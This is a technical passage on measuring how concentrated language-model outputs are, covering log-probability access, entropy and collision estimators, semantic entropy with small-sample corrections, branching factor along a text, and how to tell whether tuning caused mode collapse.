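Only some APIs return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. It found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each step. The models served by these endpoints included every available xAI model, several from OpenAI such as the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

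A survey in the watermarking paper *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a maximum of 20 tokens for OpenAI's Responses API, Google's Gemini API and Moonshot's Kimi as hosted by Cloudflare. Some models may not support an option that their API documents, so it is worth sending a test request to the exact model before planning a measurement.

Twenty tokens may hold nearly all of the probability or leave out a good deal. The operator knows how much is missing, because the listed probabilities fall short of 1 by that amount, but not how many tokens share it. Entropy is lowest if one token has all of it and highest if the tokens share it equally. For a missing probability R and V unlisted tokens, the addition to the entropy lies between these limits:

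−R ln R and R ln(V/R)

If the missing tokens hold 0.02 of the probability and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, they add between 0.08 and 0.31 nats to the entropy. The effective number of tokens is then uncertain by a factor of about 1.26.

The lower limit can be raised because no unlisted token can be more likely than the least likely listed one. Chauvin and colleagues use this bound when a token appears in one response but not in the next. If the last listed token has a probability of 0.001, at least 20 unlisted tokens must share the missing 0.02. They add at least 0.02 × ln 1,000, or 0.14 nats, to the entropy, and the uncertainty falls to a factor of 1.19.

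The limits can be very wide at an open step, as with distribution B, whose 20 most likely tokens hold only 0.719 of the probability. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the simple limits put the exponential of entropy between 2.1 and 57, and the improved ones put it between 10.2 and 57. The collision probability is barely affected, because unlisted tokens that are each below 0.001 add less than 0.0003 in total to a value of 0.490. When the list is short and the missing share is large, the inverse collision probability is much more reliable than the exponential of entropy, as long as the reader knows that it gives little information about the tail.

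Some researchers treat the missing probability as zero, as Gu and colleagues did for the models they reached through an API, which returned only five tokens per step. They first made the right check, that the five probabilities added up to nearly 1. On the flat task, a total near 1 was also a sign that the models were too concentrated, because the target puts at most 0.6 on any five numbers.

The substitute estimator avoids the problem of the missing tail because it uses only the log-probabilities of the tokens that the model drew, so it works with any service that returns them. Over a few dozen outputs, rare tokens appear about as often as they should, and the average is unbiased. The operator should sample at temperature 1 without truncation, unless the service returns log-probabilities that already reflect other settings. A short list of alternative tokens is then useful mainly for finding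 where the choices occur in the text.

The returned log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply fluctuated around their averages. The likely causes are other requests processed in the same batch and differences between the machines that handle successive requests. Temperature can't be the cause, since it affects which token the sampler draws and not the underlying scores. Averaging over repeated requests reduces the effect of these fluctuations, and estimators based on many outputs do this averaging automatically.

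### When there is only text

Without probabilities, an operator has to sample the same prompt n times, sort the outputs into groups and compute the entropy of the groups' shares of the sample. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate.

Exact matching is enough for short answers such as names or numbers, perhaps after removing differences in punctuation. It is useless for stories, because n samples would almost always all differ, giving an effective number of n.

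Semantic entropy solves this by grouping outputs that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a measure of a model's uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues developed a version in 2024 that needs only text. A second language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If the question is the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other, so they share a group. "It's in Europe" follows from "It's Paris" but doesn't imply it, so it goes in a separate group.

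The original version weights each group by the probabilities of its sampled answers, where these are available, while the text-only version uses the group's share of the answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the two track each other closely on average. At ordinary sample sizes, losing the log-probabilities matters little here because both versions share a bigger problem.

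An effective number estimated from sampled text can't exceed the number of samples, so twenty samples give at most 20. If a prompt had 1,000 equally likely answers, twenty draws would all be different 83% of the time, and the estimate would then be 20 instead of 1,000. Twenty different answers do suggest that there are more than 70 options, because twenty draws from 70 equally likely answers would contain a repeat about 95% of the time.

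Estimates in less extreme cases are biased in the same direction. The rarest options are the most likely to be missing from the sample, and their share of the probability goes to the options that do appear. Averaging over repeated batches doesn't remove this bias, though it does reduce the noise in an average of log-probabilities. McCabe and colleagues calculate that ten samples, the usual number in this field, will probably miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four meanings and their frequencies fall off as word frequencies do.

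Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count species, and their corrections transfer directly. The Good–Turing method looks at the number of options seen exactly once, f₁. A sample full of one-off sightings has probably missed a lot, and the method estimates the share of the probability that the observed options cover as:

C = 1 − f₁/n

The Chao–Shen estimator uses this coverage to correct the entropy:

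H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ)

Here pᵢ is option i's share of the sample. Multiplying by C leaves some probability for unseen options. The denominator is the probability that an option this common appears at least once in n draws. Dividing by it gives extra weight to the rare options in the sample, to account for similar ones that were missed.

Suppose ten answers fall into four groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Two groups contain only one answer, so the estimated coverage is 0.8. The plug-in estimate of the effective number of groups is 3.0, and the correction raises it to 4.1. Now suppose the grouping model wrongly separates one of the six matching answers from the others.

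| Estimate of the effective number | Correct groups (6, 2, 1, 1) | One answer wrongly separated (5, 2, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Chao–Shen | 4.1 | 6.1 |

A single grouping error adds 0.9 to the plug-in estimate but 2.0 to the corrected one, because the correction treats the stray answer as evidence of other unseen answers. McCabe and colleagues note that such errors can raise the final estimate, and they held the groups fixed in their tests. Anyone who uses a correction should first read the groups that contain only one answer, which takes a few minutes for a typical sample.

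McCabe and colleagues also propose a hybrid correction, which uses the larger of two estimates of the total number of meanings. One is k/C, where k is the number of meanings observed and C is the estimated coverage. The other is based on how strongly each answer implies the others. If every answer is different, C is zero and k/C is undefined, so only the second estimate applies. They then replace the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula with k divided by the estimated total. Treating coverage as a share of the meanings rather than of the probability is exact only if all meanings are equally common. Unseen meanings tend to be rarer than seen ones, so k/C is probably still too low.

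Each of the three methods used ten samples to approximate the semantic entropy computed from 100 samples. The tests covered five open models, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

The gain depended on how many answers a question allowed. For Gemma-3 on biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers, the error was 1.79 for the plug-in estimate, 1.10 for Chao–Shen and 0.69 for the hybrid. In terms of effective numbers, a typical plug-in estimate was off by a factor of 3.8 and a typical hybrid estimate by 2.3. On HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer, the same model's errors were only 0.09, 0.08 and 0.06, so there was little to correct.

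The true errors are probably larger. The reference can't show more than 100 meanings, while some questions in one of the sets have up to 722 acceptable ones, and McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy with probabilities has the same downward bias. A corrected estimate from ten samples is good enough to distinguish a prompt with two common answers from one with ten, but not to tell whether a prompt has 50 or 500.

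Collision probability is easier to estimate than entropy from a small sample. The share of pairs of outputs that match is an unbiased estimate of it at any sample size. In the correct grouping above, 16 of the 45 pairs match, which gives 0.36 and, taking the inverse, an effective number of 2.8. Squaring and adding the groups' shares gives 0.42 instead, because that calculation also compares each answer with itself. Rare options have little effect on collision probability, so missing them barely changes the estimate. But if no pairs match, the estimate is zero and its inverse is infinite, and an operator can conclude only that more samples are needed.

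Most people use semantic entropy for another purpose, to flag answers that may be wrong. McCabe and colleagues found that their estimated number of meanings did this better than semantic entropy and as well as most of the more elaborate methods they compared. They caution that all of these methods measure how varied the answers are, not whether they are correct. The methods will therefore flag good answers to a question that has many of them, and miss a mistake that the model repeats every time.

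## How concentration changes while a model writes

The branching factor (BF) describes a whole output with one average. To see whether the options narrow or widen along the way, an analyst can plot the same quantity by position. This means sampling outputs for a prompt, computing the next-token entropy at each position t, averaging over the outputs that reach that position and taking the exponential:

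BF(t) = exp((1/Mₜ) × Σ Hₜ)

Here Hₜ is one output's next-token entropy at position t, and Mₜ is the number of outputs that reach that position. A value of 3 at position 40 means the model effectively has three options for the next token after writing 39 tokens.

The curve can move even when the entropy per token stays constant within each output. In the earlier example, one output has 10 tokens at 0.1 nats each and the other has 100 tokens at 1.0 nat each. The curve is at 1.73 for the first ten positions, then jumps to 2.72 only because the short output has ended. If the analyst instead counts the finished output as having zero entropy, the curve drops to 1.65. Plotting short and long outputs separately avoids both errors.

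Smoothing can also hide sudden changes. Yang and colleagues compute BF every five tokens and plot a moving average with a smoothing factor of 0.1. If 0.1 is the weight on each new point, the plotted average takes seven points, or 35 tokens, to reflect half of a sudden drop.

### The usual fall in BF

Yang and colleagues plotted these curves for base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They used five tasks: answering MMLU exam questions, writing on a topic while avoiding banned words, continuing news articles, continuing stories from a human-written plot, and continuing strings of random tokens.

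BF usually fell as the text grew, though not at every token. The gap between base and aligned models was often widest at the start, where it could be as large as 12 for the base model against 1.2 for the aligned one. An aligned model that starts at 1.2 has little room to fall, since BF can't go below 1. Giving the model more of the plot or article mostly changed where BF started and how fast it fell, and the curves for one task ended at roughly the same level. BF also tended to fall in summarisation, with multilingual prompts, and in models from the OLMo-2 and Qwen3 families.

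The random strings are the surprising case, because the prompt has no meaning to guide the model. But the continuation may acquire some. If the model drifts into computer code after a page of random tokens, each new line will be easier to predict than the last. The model might also start repeating itself, which would lower BF too.

### Replacing the model's own text with random tokens

Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to what they call autoregressive self-narrowing, a tendency for the next-token distribution to concentrate as a model conditions on more of its own text. In their account, alignment sets how low the curve lies and how steeply it drops at first, but the fall itself doesn't depend on alignment. They tested this as follows:

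1. Let the model write normally and record BF by position.
2. Replace the first 30 or 60 tokens of its output with the same number of random tokens.
3. Let the model continue from there, and plot BF at the true position in the text.

In three pairs of base and aligned models, BF jumped where the random tokens ended and then generally fell again. The aligned models' BF stayed lower throughout and returned to its previous level faster. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's curve is harder to interpret because its BF ranged only from about 1.1 to 1.4, where sampling noise can change the curve's shape.

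The test shows that the fall can restart partway through a text and that it also occurs in base models. It is weaker evidence that the model's own authorship matters, because the replacement prefix was both gibberish and not the model's own text. Using a fluent passage by another writer would separate the two effects. If BF jumped after gibberish but not after the fluent passage, the jump would reflect incoherence rather than the loss of the model's own text.

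In another experiment, Yang and colleagues introduced new information more realistically. They gave each model a task, a current state, a partial plan and one message from the environment, then measured BF in the model's continuation. In one scenario, a warehouse robot carries a fragile package along corridor B. In the control message, the robot has reached the corridor and the package is stable. In the adversarial message, a cart is blocking the corridor and the robot's grip may be failing. A third version of the message contains random characters.

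Both the bad news and the random characters raised BF compared with the control. The effect was largest in the less aligned models and sometimes close to zero in the most heavily aligned ones. Some of the increase after bad news is probably appropriate, because a blocked corridor leaves several sensible next steps. An unchanged BF doesn't mean that the message had no effect, since the model may have switched to a new plan with its outputs just as concentrated as before. The experiment had only four scenarios (the others were a chess endgame, a debugging job and a rescue drone), so it is better evidence that surprises can raise BF than of how much they usually raise it.

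### Base models whose entropy rises

Earlier work found the opposite trend. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) had four models continue passages of real text, sampling from the full next-token distribution. Two were LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and two were transformers, the kind used in current language models. The researchers averaged the entropy at each word position across more than 500 continuations.

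| Model | Effective number of next words on real text | At word 700 of its own text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM trained on news | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer trained on news | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 |

The left-hand column shows each model's starting level, which is its perplexity on human text. GPT-2's effective number of options more than doubled as it wrote.

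These models are old, but the rise persists in much larger ones, as Cao, Valiant and Liang found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025). They tested base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution and wrote up to 1,024 more, with 5,000 examples per setting. Entropy per step rose along the output. The models' average surprise at the human-written continuations stayed flat or fell slightly. (A match between the two quantities is called entropy calibration.)

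The flat line for human text is also relevant to the prefix experiment. If a longer context were enough to narrow a model's options substantially, the model's surprisal on human text should fall substantially too. It does not do so after the first 128 tokens, which gives some support to the idea that a model's own text has a special effect. But in this setting the effect widened the model's options.

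Cao and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to accumulated errors. During training, a model predicts each token from correct preceding text, but when it generates, it has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes. Braverman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model writes perfectly but has a small chance at each token of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, about half of the outputs will have switched by token 700. Average entropy then rises smoothly, although each output's entropy jumps at most once.

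Larger models would presumably make fewer mistakes, so it is natural to expect the rise to disappear with scale. To see why it might not, Cao and colleagues analyse a simplified model that derails after producing any token it saw only once in training. Suppose the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, the chance of derailing at each step is then proportional to:

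m^(1/α − 1)

Ten times as much data would cut the chance by a factor of 2.2 for their programming data, where α is about 1.5, but by a factor of only 1.3 for their stories, where α is about 1.11. More training data also bring in new rare tokens, so unfamiliar tokens become less common only slowly.

The measurements roughly follow this pattern. On stories and Wikipedia passages, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, while on code it rose more slowly in larger models. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm the theory.

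There is also some evidence that particular word choices drive the rise. Braverman and colleagues adjusted one of their LSTMs to make a word less likely if the model would be very uncertain right after it. This lowered the effective number of next words in long outputs by almost 20.

### What could reconcile the two results

Model family alone can't explain the direction of the curve, because Yang et al. and Cao et al. both tested Llama-2 and Llama-3 base models. Their settings differed in other ways.

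| Study | Truncation | Text before the output | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Top-p 0.9 | A task prompt, sometimes meaningless | Down |
| Braverman and colleagues | None | Real text | Up |
| Cao and colleagues | None | At least 128 tokens, mostly human-written | Up |

Truncation is the most likely explanation. If unlikely tokens outside the nucleus hold an average of 5% of the probability, a 100-token output sampled without truncation will contain about five of them, and only about 1 output in 170 will contain none. Top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes these tokens, which removes many of the chances for the output to derail.

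Truncation also affects the measurement, because Yang and colleagues calculate entropy after removing the tail. That alone may not reverse a trend. In the earlier example, truncation made distribution B, which has many rare tokens, look 2.8 times as spread out as A instead of four times, so a move from A to B would still show up as a clear rise. Truncation's effect on what the model writes therefore probably matters more than its effect on the measurement.

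Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) came closest to directly testing how concentration changes as a model writes in *Mirostat*, which proposes a sampling method for keeping surprise near a chosen level. They used the smallest GPT-2 model to generate ten 900-token continuations of one passage at each of several truncation settings. With strong truncation, average surprise fell as the text grew, and the model began to repeat itself. With weak truncation, surprise rose and the text became incoherent. At moderate settings, surprise levelled off.

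Truncation can therefore reverse the trend with the same model and passage. But this result comes from one small model and one passage, and the measure was surprise under the full distribution, not BF. It is still an inference that the Llama base models' falling curves would rise without truncation.

The starting point may also matter, though this too is an inference. A short plot leaves the style, narrator and format open, so a base model's options can narrow quickly as the text establishes them. After 128 tokens of someone's story, much of this is already settled. The same model's output could narrow at first and drift later, and the two studies might have captured different stages.

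A direct test would generate outputs from the same prompts with and without truncation, and calculate both the full and the truncated entropy for every output. This would separate the effect of truncation on the text from its effect on the measurement. Repeating the test with short prompts and with 128-token openings would show how much the starting point contributes.

In the meantime, a falling curve is not in itself a sign that a model is writing coherently. In one example from Basu and colleagues, GPT-2 continued a passage about Claude Shannon and Alan Turing with top-p at 0.4 and ended up repeating a sentence about a cipher. Its surprise averaged 1.5 bits per token, compared with 5.3 for the original human text. An operator can check for such loops by counting repeated phrases of n tokens:

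repetition = 1 − (distinct phrases / all phrases)

If repetition climbs as BF falls, the model is probably stuck.

### Reasoning models compared at the same length

Models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer tend to give results that vary less between attempts. Yang and colleagues measured this on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. The DeepSeek models in the table are Llama models that DeepSeek trained on worked solutions from its reasoning model R1.

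| Model | BF | Standard deviation of accuracy, one answer per question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 36.4 |

Among models of the same size, a lower BF goes with more stable results. This does not hold across sizes, since the two DeepSeek models have the same BF but the smaller one's standard deviation is almost twice as large.

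If BF falls along an output, a long chain of reasoning could stabilise the answer just by placing it late in the text, where few options remain. To test this, Yang and colleagues cut MMLU outputs at the same series of lengths for each model and calculated BF up to each cut. The DeepSeek models had a lower BF than the corresponding instruction-tuned Llama models at every length, including the shortest, so length alone does not explain their stability.

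Length could still contribute, because two models may be writing different kinds of content at the same position. At token 25, one model may be well into its answer while a reasoning model is still restating the question, and restated text is easy to predict. Comparing BF only over the tokens that state the final answer would better test whether the reasoning has settled that answer.

### Restarting an answer partway through

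If a model commits to an answer as it writes, resampling from a late point should offer few real alternatives. Yang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MMLU by keeping the model's output up to token 25 or token 200, sampling a new continuation and scoring the result. Accuracy fell in both cases, and more sharply at token 200. They conclude that changing direction late is more error-prone and that anyone sampling several answers should branch early, while the branching factor (BF) is still high.

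The fall in accuracy is hard to explain from the procedure as described. The new continuation comes from the model's own distribution, so by the product rule the combined output is as likely as it would have been in an ordinary run. Average accuracy should therefore match that of ordinary outputs, wherever the restart happens.

Accuracy could fall if the kept openings came mainly from correct answers, if the continuations used different sampling settings, or if the score was a majority vote over several continuations of one opening. In the dissertation, Yang describes a similar experiment scored by majority vote, in which early branching gave higher accuracy than late branching.

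Sampling many continuations of one opening can make a majority vote less accurate, even if each answer is as likely to be correct as before. Suppose 80% of openings lead to a correct answer 90% of the time, and the other 20% lead to one only 10% of the time. Any single answer is correct 74% of the time, whether the model wrote it in one run or restarted from an opening it had already written. A majority vote over many independent answers would nearly always be right, because most of the answers would be correct. A vote over many continuations of one opening would be right only about 80% of the time, because a bad opening makes most of its continuations wrong.

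The advice to branch early would then be sound, but because late branches share mistakes, not because they are worse. The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model and two positions, so it can't establish either reason in general. It also can't separate the effect of BF from that of position, because a later restart both keeps more text and starts from a lower BF. Restarting at high-entropy and low-entropy tokens near the same position would help, as would reporting single-answer accuracy and majority votes separately.

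### The choices that an average curve hides

Suppose one token in ten is an equal choice among ten options and the other nine are certain. The entropy averages 0.23 nats per token, which gives a BF of 1.26. If the open choices fall at different positions in different outputs, the curve is flat at 1.26, even though each token's effective number of options is either 1 or 10. Plotting percentiles would reveal the pattern, because the median is 1 and the 95th percentile is 10.

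Aligning outputs by what is happening in them can also help. For example, an analyst could average the entropy at the first token of each sentence, or at the step where a solution chooses its method, instead of at token 50. This matters for training as well as measurement, since some training methods single out high-entropy tokens.

High entropy doesn't guarantee that a choice matters. A model may be split between "big" and "large", but the answer to a physics problem won't depend on which word it writes. A choice can also matter when entropy is low. If the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.95 and a minus sign 0.05, the entropy is only 0.20 nats, but the answer may depend on the sign.

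One way to measure how much a choice matters is to ask how far it reduces the uncertainty about the final answer:

reduction = H(answer | text so far) − Σ pᵢ H(answer | text so far, token i)

The reduction is zero for choosing between "big" and "large". If each sign always leads to a different answer, choosing the sign removes all 0.20 nats of uncertainty. To estimate the reduction, an analyst can insert each candidate token, sample several continuations and count their final answers. This takes a lot of computation, since sampling twenty continuations for each of two candidates at 200 positions would require 8,000 continuations for a single output.

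Cao and colleagues use a related quantity, future entropy, which is the total entropy of the text that follows a given opening. One can estimate it by sampling continuations and averaging their total surprise. This doesn't require identifying a final answer, so it also works for stories. Future entropy shows whether a candidate token would make the rest of the text more or less predictable, but it counts differences in wording as well as meaning.

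## Telling whether tuning has caused mode collapse

To establish that tuning has caused mode collapse, an analyst has to show that it narrowed the model's output distribution and that the missing answers would have been acceptable. A low branching factor (BF) in the aligned model isn't enough, because the base model may have been just as concentrated, or the prompt may have only one good answer. The analyst can use probabilities to show the narrowing but needs samples to judge what went missing.

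### Comparing an aligned model with its base

Yang and colleagues found that, at temperature 1, the overall branching factor (BF) of base models was usually 2 to 5 times that of their aligned versions. The gap was often widest at the start of an answer, with a BF as high as 12 for the base model against 1.2 for the aligned one, so a strongly tuned model's openings may barely vary.

A large ratio can still be harmless. The highest ratio, about 10, came from prompts of random tokens. A base model can continue gibberish in many ways, while an aligned model probably replies with a stock request for clarification, which is what most users would want.

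Temperature 1 is the better setting for this test, because a low temperature shrinks the difference in BF between a base model and its tuned version. In the earlier comparison of reasoning models, at temperature 0.6, Llama-3-70B's BF was barely higher than that of its instruction-tuned version. The task was different too, so temperature may not be the only reason the difference was smaller.

The prompt format is harder to hold constant. Yang and colleagues gave the aligned models their official chat templates, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, so the comparison changed the input as well as the model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites work by Yun and colleagues (2025) in which chat templates themselves reduced diversity. Running the aligned model with and without its template would show how much of the gap comes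 from the format.

Model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt also affect BF. To rank these factors against tuning, Yang and colleagues changed one at a time, averaged the absolute change in BF and divided by the total for all four:

share of a factor = its average change in BF / sum of the average changes for all factors

In a made-up example, if tuning changed BF by 4.0 on average, model size by 0.5, model generation by 0.3 and the prompt by 0.2, tuning's share would be 80%. In the Llama models, tuning's share reached or came close to 80% on every task. Prompt information and model size had the next largest shares for exam questions and news, while model generation mattered more for stories and for writing that had to avoid banned words. Adding information to the prompt didn't always lower BF, and longer lists of banned words raised it.

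The ranking depends on the range tested for each factor. The models had either 8 to 13 billion parameters or 70 billion, and including a much smaller model might have given size a larger share. Raw differences in BF also give most weight to the settings where the base model's BF is very high. But tuning leads by a wide margin, so neither problem is likely to change which factor comes first in these models.

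Yang and colleagues also tested whether the aligned models' outputs were concentrated because the prompts resembled their training data. They scored each prompt by the average log-probability of its least likely 20% of tokens, which tends to be higher for text a model has seen. This score correlated negatively with BF in some models and positively in others, so familiar prompts don't explain the general pattern.

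### Finding the stage that narrowed the model

When a developer releases a model's intermediate versions, an analyst can repeat the comparison after each stage of tuning. The results differ between models.

| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | BF on stories | −42.3% | −20.5% | |
| OLMo-2 13B | BF on stories | −14.9% | −25.6% | |
| RLHFlow models | BF on stories | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 | 2.35 to 2.17 |
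| OLMo 3 7B Think | Difference in meaning | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Difference in meaning | −38% | −23% | −5% |

The first three rows come from Yang and colleagues. SFT narrowed the smaller OLMo-2 model's outputs the most, while DPO narrowed the larger one's the most, so the stage with the largest effect can differ even within a model family. The RLHFlow models, from an open project on preference training, went through SFT and then either DPO or RL. SFT removed 0.54 nats per token, and either DPO or RL removed only another 0.08.

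Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs, kept BF higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh outputs expose the model to answers that a fixed dataset would miss. That explanation is doubtful, because PPO, the RL method in the same comparison, also trains on the model's latest outputs, yet it narrowed them as much as ordinary DPO did.

In the last two rows, Karouzos and colleagues report diversity as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The two lines of OLMo 3, Think and Instruct, went through the same three types of training with different data. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two teacher models, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources.

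Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. This further round of SFT, on broader data, reduced the loss to 38%, so SFT can restore some diversity as well as remove it.

The third line, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and kept 93% of the base model's diversity after RL. It also remained much less reliable, as its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think.

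Think's answers were still alike when it didn't write out its reasoning first, so the narrowing was already in the trained model. Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block to make the model answer directly. Accuracy fell on all six tasks with checkable answers, by 8% to 32%, but diversity didn't recover, apart from small increases on stories and on a test of instruction following.

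Other studies also disagree about which stage of tuning reduces diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) scored diversity by how surprising each new answer is given the earlier ones. On two sets of prompts, OLMo-2 7B's score fell after SFT, after DPO and again after RL. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

An analyst therefore can't assume that a finding about a tuning stage in one model holds for another. Most developers don't release the intermediate versions, and some don't release the base model either. Without the base model, an analyst can show that the aligned model's outputs are concentrated, but not that tuning caused it.

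### Where the narrowing applies

A heavily tuned model can have low entropy on its own answers and much higher entropy on other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the next-token entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat answers and on ordinary web text without chat formatting. The median was 0.02 nats (1.02 effective options) on its own answers and 1.74 nats (5.7 effective options) on the web text.

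Those two kinds of text differ in author, format and subject. To separate the effects, Asvin G. and Lindsey collected answers to the same 20 prompts from five aligned models. They placed each answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or in plain text, and calculated Llama's entropy on each one. In all three formats, entropy was lower on Llama's own answers than on the other models' answers, and it was lowest when Llama's own answers were in the assistant's turn. On the same texts, the base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on Llama's own answers, and format had only a modest effect.

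When Asvin G. and Lindsey repeated the test with each of the five models as the evaluator, every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so Llama's answers being easier to predict probably doesn't explain the earlier result. The difference in entropy between a model's own answers and the others' was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

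The OLMo 3 32B base model showed no difference in entropy between its own text and other models' text. After SFT, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to the user's turn and to plain text, and RL made it larger.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as an implicit ability to recognise self-written text, but they trace part of it to a simpler mechanism. The model's next-token entropy was lower after tokens it considered likely, and a model's own samples consist mostly of such tokens. The entropy difference alone therefore isn't strong evidence of a separate ability to recognise its own text.

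The choice of text matters more to the diagnosis than the interpretation does. Measuring an aligned model on web articles could miss most of the narrowing that users encounter in chat. Measuring the base model on web text and the aligned model on its own answers would exaggerate the effect of tuning. Both models should generate their own answers to the same prompts, with the aligned model in its normal role.

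A system prompt can change the result too. With Llama, entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and processed text as the default assistant. It was slightly higher when the model did both as another character, such as a pirate, and higher again when it wrote text as one character and processed it as another. A developer whose product uses a custom character should run the test with that character.

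The narrowing can also affect an answer's topic. On open-ended prompts, the topic was largely fixed before the first token of the answer in aligned models, but not in base models. Starting the answer on a different topic raised the aligned model's entropy. A narrower range of topics is closer to what people mean by mode collapse than a preference for opening with "Sure", but confirming mode collapse still requires comparing the answers.

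### Confirming the collapse in samples

BF counts token choices, which may have little to do with content. In the two earlier examples from Yang and colleagues, a choice between two near-synonyms gave a BF of 2, while a rare branch (probability 0.01) leading to a very different text left BF close to 1.

A larger sample is more likely to reveal the rare branch. A batch of 16 outputs would miss it 85% of the time, making the model look completely collapsed. A batch of 500 would include it more than 99% of the time, showing that the model strongly prefers one answer but can give another. That difference matters when choosing a remedy.

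Scores for individual texts don't help detect mode collapse, however good they are. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced 512 passages of real web text with 512 copies of a single passage, then applied two common checks. The first was perplexity under an older model, GPT-2-large, where a low score suggests fluent text. The second was the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, where a high score suggests a varied vocabulary.

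| Collection | Perplexity | Entropy within each text |
|---|---|---|
| 512 real passages | 15.14 | 5.443 nats |
| One passage copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 nats |

The copies scored better than the real passages on both checks. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a passage that would score well, so an ordinary collapsed model might not score as well. But neither check compares one output with another, so neither can detect repetition between outputs. BF calculated from the sampler's own probabilities would detect it, because a sampler that always produces the same text has a BF of 1.

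A search for exact duplicates would catch the copies but miss near-copies. Jiang and colleagues also made 512 versions of one article by changing its names and numbers. No two were identical, although they had the same token at 986 of 1,024 positions.

A more reliable check compares outputs in several ways. Karouzos and colleagues counted distinct phrases, measured how far apart outputs were in meaning, and tested whether outputs contradicted one another. They also calculated the Vendi score, which uses the similarities between outputs to estimate the effective number of distinct outputs. The score is 1 for two identical outputs, 2 for two unrelated ones, and about 1.4 for two with a similarity of 0.8.

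These measures can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, the phrase score rose from 0.23 for the OLMo 3 base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories in a batch of 16 to about 2.6. Think's stories were more alike even though their wording was more varied, so an analyst who counted only phrases would have concluded that tuning had increased diversity.

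Earlier work also found that sampled outputs were less diverse after tuning. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts. In *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that base models produced more diverse outputs than aligned models.

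Someone still has to decide which differences between outputs matter. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. One had seen a model write stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wasn't sure whether to call them similar. A publisher could reasonably say yes because the characters repeat, while someone who only needs plot outlines could reasonably say no.

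Reif and colleagues also tested two ways of displaying a batch of outputs. People compared the diversity of two batches more accurately with a graph that merged shared wording into common paths, but they identified specific differences more accurately from a plain list. Reading a list after the scores is therefore a useful last check, especially for names and other details that a general score may not reflect.

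### Checking whether the lost answers were acceptable

Tuning is supposed to remove wrong answers, and removing them lowers diversity, as mode collapse does. If a program can check the answers, an analyst can separate the two effects by measuring diversity among all outputs and then among only the correct ones.

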